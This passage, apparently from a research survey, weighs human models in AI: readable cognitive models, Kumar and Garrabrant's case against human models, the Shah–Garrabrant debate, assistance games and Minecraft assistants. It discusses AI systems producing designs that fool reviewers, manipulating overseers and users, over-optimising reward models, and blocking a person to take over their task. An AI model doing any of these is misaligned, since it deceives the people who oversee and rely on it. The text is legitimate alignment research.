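Training an agent often violates the last condition, because the agent can lead people into situations that are not in the data. An explanation would help in those situations. A model with a human-like memory limit would predict that people lose track when an assistant lists 20 options, even if no recorded assistant had done so. A model without the limit could predict every recorded conversation well, yet an assistant trained with it could still learn to give long lists. An explanation therefore matters more for a simulated partner for an agent that is free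 to try new things than for a judge that scores familiar kinds of answers.

Another reply is that models like Centaur help researchers find explanations. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a tool for this and describe turning it into a theory as the next step. The improved product rule and the theories found by Jagadish's team support their view, since people can read both and test them without Centaur. But neither result shows how Centaur makes its predictions, so they don't answer the critics' point about Centaur itself.

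### How accurate readable models are

Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by using models that are readable from the start. How much accuracy they would lose depends on the task.

| Task and measure | Readable model | Less readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing products with good or bad ratings (AIC, lower is better) | Mixture of two strategies: 71.7 | Centaur: 72.5 |
| Magic-carpet task (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) | Learning-and-planning model: 0.59 | Centaur: 0.51 |
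| Judging responses on RewardBench 2 (higher is better) | SARM: 73.6 | Skywork-Llama-8B: 71.8 |

Nothing was lost in the product task, where each choice depends on a few ratings. The study of gambles that Ho and Griffiths describe had a similar result. It used small networks to fill in parts of a readable theory, which offers a compromise between a fully readable theory and a large network.

The magic-carpet task is harder because people learn from trial to trial and differ in how they learn. The 0.59 figure comes from Da Pelo and colleagues, who used a readable model fitted to other participants in the same experiment. As in the earlier comparisons, only Centaur could adapt to each person, so part of the gap may come from the readable model's lack of information about the individual rather than from its readability.

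SARM scored higher than a conventional reward model trained on similar data, but two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2. SARM is also much harder to read than the product rule, because only its last step is a simple sum, and the features in that sum come from half of a large language model.

Programs can be hard to interpret too. Take-The-Best has two adjustable parameters, both of which describe how often people choose at random. The theory that compares each difference with the largest one has six, which control how much reliability matters, how strongly a large difference overshadows small ones, and how random the choices are. Two people with the same program but different settings could behave quite differently, so a developer would need to know both the program and its settings to predict what either person would do.

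## Arguments for and against building advanced AI on human models

An advanced AI system might be safer without any model of people, even an accurate and readable one. In early 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* gave several reasons for caution about using such models as a basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

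They distinguish people's actual preferences, meaning what people would want after reflection, from procedures for evaluating those preferences, such as asking for approval after a quick look. They use "human model" to mean a model of these procedures, such as one that predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. The term also includes models that imitate human thinking or behaviour for other purposes, so it covers reward models, user simulators and cloned players.

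### Checks that depend on approval

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AGI system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers try it on made-up cities, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. How much this should reassure them depends on how they built the system:

1. Reviewers can't observe whether a design satisfies people's actual preferences, only whether it looks good to them.
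2. Some bad designs look good, and they may be easier to produce than good ones.
3. A system without a model of people would produce such a design only by accident.
4. A system built to predict approval can search for whatever reviewers will approve, including bad designs that look good.
5. Approval is therefore weaker evidence of quality if the system was built to predict it.

Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. If the system has learned what reviewers overlook, they might approve 80 per cent of its bad designs. The probability then falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent before review.

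Kumar and Garrabrant say that human review is no longer an independent audit when the system was trained with a human model. They compare it to an exam for students who have studied past papers instead of the subject. A similar problem arises even without a human model. If developers keep adjusting a system until reviewers stop finding flaws, the adjustments also favour flaws that reviewers miss. This problem is milder because developers adjust a system far less often than a training algorithm does.

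The argument applies only if approval influences what the system produces. Gao's team tested a case where it does and found, as expected, that the reward model's score kept rising after the true score had peaked.

### Manipulation and other consequences of bugs

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument concerns developers who have a sound theory of safe AI but implement it incorrectly. A system's behaviour depends on what it has learned, and a bug changes that dependence in unintended ways. If the system has learned a lot about people, its faulty behaviour can use that knowledge, so the worst outcomes are more likely with human models.

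Manipulation is the most important example. A good psychological model can predict which mistakes overseers will make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will react. In the paper's words, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." For instance, an assistant that can predict that a user will misread a warning can use the same prediction to reword the warning or to exploit the mistake.

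A bug could also reverse the sign of the system's objective. A puzzle-solving system with this bug would fail at puzzles, but a system meant to satisfy people's preferences would act against those preferences. And if a system accurately represents what people value and acts to protect it, other parties could gain by threatening what people value.

Two further arguments are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and mistreating it would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". Also, because people pursue goals, a system trained to predict them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this second risk only slightly.

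### What avoiding human models would cost

The paper concedes that doing without human models would be difficult. A system that only proves theorems would not obviously help bring about a good future. Explicit instructions tend to leave out things people care about, and it is hard to see how a machine could fill the gaps without modelling people. Some tasks may also require human-like thinking. Even puzzles reveal something about the people who wrote them, and the designer of a transport system would find it hard to ignore the people who will use it. The paper does not treat its arguments as decisive. It recommends more practical work on methods that don't need human models, such as ways to contain a system or limit its side effects, alongside work on methods that do.

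Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, discussed the question with Garrabrant in February 2021. An edited transcript appears in Bensinger (2021), *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then, Garrabrant's main concern was whether people could tell from a system's internal workings what it was doing. If a system is supposed to think only about physics, any sign that it is thinking about people is a warning. But if it has to think about people to do its job, inspectors must distinguish legitimate thoughts about them from manipulative ones, which is much harder.

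Shah agreed that modelling people is close to manipulating them. His main reply was that avoiding human models also means giving up human oversight of the system's reasoning. Suppose physicists grade each step of a system's work as well as its final answer. Their grades can correct bad reasoning that happens to give the right answer, but the system also learns about the physicists from them. To prevent that, developers would have to grade only the results, and the system could then reach them by reasoning that nobody would have approved.

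Shah at first argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, not on where its feedback comes from. During the conversation, he accepted that grading a physics system's reasoning could give it a lot of additional information about people. Such grading would add very little for a sales or marketing system, because its task already requires a model of people. He also thought that keeping systems ignorant of people would offer less protection as they became more capable. A system with its own goals and far greater intelligence than people could learn about them quickly once that became useful.

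They still disagreed about two things:

- **Oversight.** Garrabrant thought that 20 years of work might make it possible to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but saw no hope of distinguishing manipulation from legitimate reasoning about them. Shah was much more optimistic.
- **Priorities.** Shah thought that an approach with very little human modelling was far less likely to succeed, and wanted most of the effort to go into oversight. Garrabrant gave it a small chance too, but considered it neglected and wanted to keep both options open because their risks are different.

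Shah nevertheless favoured steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering, which need little human modelling. Neither side had measurements of how well people can oversee such systems, so the dispute was mostly about forecasts.

### Helping a person whose goal is hidden

The argument for human models is that an assistant can use them to work out what someone wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. It is a stochastic game like the one defined earlier, except that both players receive the same reward, R(s, h, a; θ), and only the person knows θ, which describes the goal. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. It is therefore trying to achieve the person's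 goal rather than to win approval.

In the paper's example, the person and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who considers only their own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02 points. If the robot assumes that people act this way, it infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each item, their own turn is worth 0.02 points less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. People who understand the robot therefore have a reason to act differently than they would alone. If both play optimally, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

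A robot can't interpret a person's action without a model of how that person chooses. For example, someone who values a paperclip at 0.9 points and a staple at 0.1 might make two staples because they expect the robot to make the paperclips. If the robot infers that the person prefers staples, it makes 90 more, worth 9 points. If its model accounts for the person's expectation, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 81 points.

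### When the model of the person is wrong

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares people who only pursue a goal ("literal" people) with people who also try to teach it ("teachers"). Suppose a robot sees someone walk on a pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed, which it initially considers as likely as not. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. After seeing the person on the pavement, the robot lowers its probability that the grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3 if it assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is a teacher. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher can therefore become certain that the grass is forbidden when it is allowed.

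They prove that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. The results rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. a teaching person with a robot that expects teaching
2. a teaching person with a robot that expects literal behaviour
3. a literal person with a robot that expects literal behaviour
4. a literal person with a robot that expects teaching

Result 1 is at least as good as result 2, and result 3 is at least as good as result 4, because in results 1 and 3 the robot gives its best response to the person it is actually working with. Result 2 is at least as good as result 3 because the proof assumes that people who teach do no worse with a literal-minded robot than people who don't.

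Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations by 60 people, who moved through a grid in which some colours of tile were safe and others lost them points. The robot designed to assume people were teaching did slightly worse than the one designed to take demonstrations literally, even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Its model of teaching had been tuned to human demonstrations and predicted them fairly well. Having the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. They conclude that a model that predicts people better does not necessarily help a robot infer their goals better.

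Modelling people's biases wrongly can harm reward inference more than the biases themselves do. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who takes a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of people's irrationality harmed the robot's inferences much more than switching from one correctly modelled kind of irrationality to another. More encouragingly, in the experiments in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), inferred rewards consistently improved as the human models became more accurate.

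### Assistance games at scale

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built, the goal is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible house plans. Each correct block adds a point and each incorrect one subtracts a point. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to build nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong.

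The researchers also tried counting only the points from the assistant's own actions. They warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves. The researchers trained assistants with eight human models. The table compares three of them with people. Prediction error is each model's negative log-likelihood on the actions people took when building alone.

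| Human model | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to build well (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

The clone predicted people best but built much too slowly. Adding planning made its predictions slightly worse but brought its building speed much closer to a person's. Models that combined cloning with planning produced the best assistants overall when the researchers tested each assistant with the other human models. The clone in the table learned from only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

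Real players rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. It significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break. It also learned from corrections, removing similar misplaced blocks after a player had removed one or two. The study did not include an assistant trained on human ratings, so it does not show that assistance games work better than the usual method for chat assistants.

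Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the reward depends on the real goal and fooling the person earns nothing. This works in training when developers can write the goal down, as a house plan or software tests that the user can't see. For chat assistants, they propose that one language model play a user with a described task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. Hiding the goal from the assistant this way resembles the training by Suh and colleagues. But the assistant could still learn to exploit the judge's errors. Assistance games also don't reduce an assistant's ability to manipulate people, since it still learns to predict how they will react.

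*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to conversation without further training. Its method, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and estimates how much each answer would improve the result. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that someone who asks for an omelette is happy with ordinary milk. A question that settles the matter raises the chance of using the right milk from 80 to 100 per cent, so it is worth asking only if that gain outweighs the inconvenience to the user.

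In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer. All these users were language models, and REVOIR has not yet been tested with real people.

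### Systems trained on human text

Kumar and Garrabrant noted that a system trained on text and video made by people was much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world. Developers now train leading AI systems on human text, so it is too late to keep those systems from developing human models. Avoiding human models is still practical for specialised systems. Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

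Training on text weakens the case against giving AI systems human feedback on their reasoning. If a system already contains detailed information about people, withholding feedback does little to limit what information it has about them, and developers still lose the oversight that Shah wanted to preserve.

The argument about independent checks still applies, because it concerns what training rewards as well as what a system knows. A model can learn from text to predict what people will approve of, and training with a reward model then makes it more likely to give answers that win approval. Developers can make a check more independent by using evidence that does not depend on approval, such as whether a refund reached the right account. New raters from the same population help less, since an answer that misled the original raters will probably mislead the new ones too.

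The argument about manipulation has also become more pressing, as assistants trained on simulated users' ratings have already learned to manipulate those users. Some developers are deliberately giving assistants more knowledge of people. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) trains assistants on replies written by a model that could see a simulated user's beliefs, goals and circumstances, on the grounds that good help has to take these into account. The same understanding could make assistants better at manipulation.

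Garrabrant's concern about inspection applies mainly to opaque models. A chat assistant has to think about its users to help them, so an inspector can't treat every thought about a person as a warning sign. If the model of people is readable, like the rule for choosing between products, an inspector can see all of its assumptions, but would also have to check how the assistant uses the model. Developers can partly inspect AssistanceZero by comparing its predictions of the goal and the person's next move with the actual goal and move, but they can't see how the network arrives at those predictions.

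Making a model readable would help less with the other risks. A reversed sign would be easier to find, but a clear list of what people value would be at least as useful to someone making threats as an unreadable model. A system could still exploit gaps in a readable model of approval, although reviewers would have a better chance of spotting those gaps. Mind crime and unexpected agents are concerns about large, detailed models and are hard to imagine in a formula with a few parameters.
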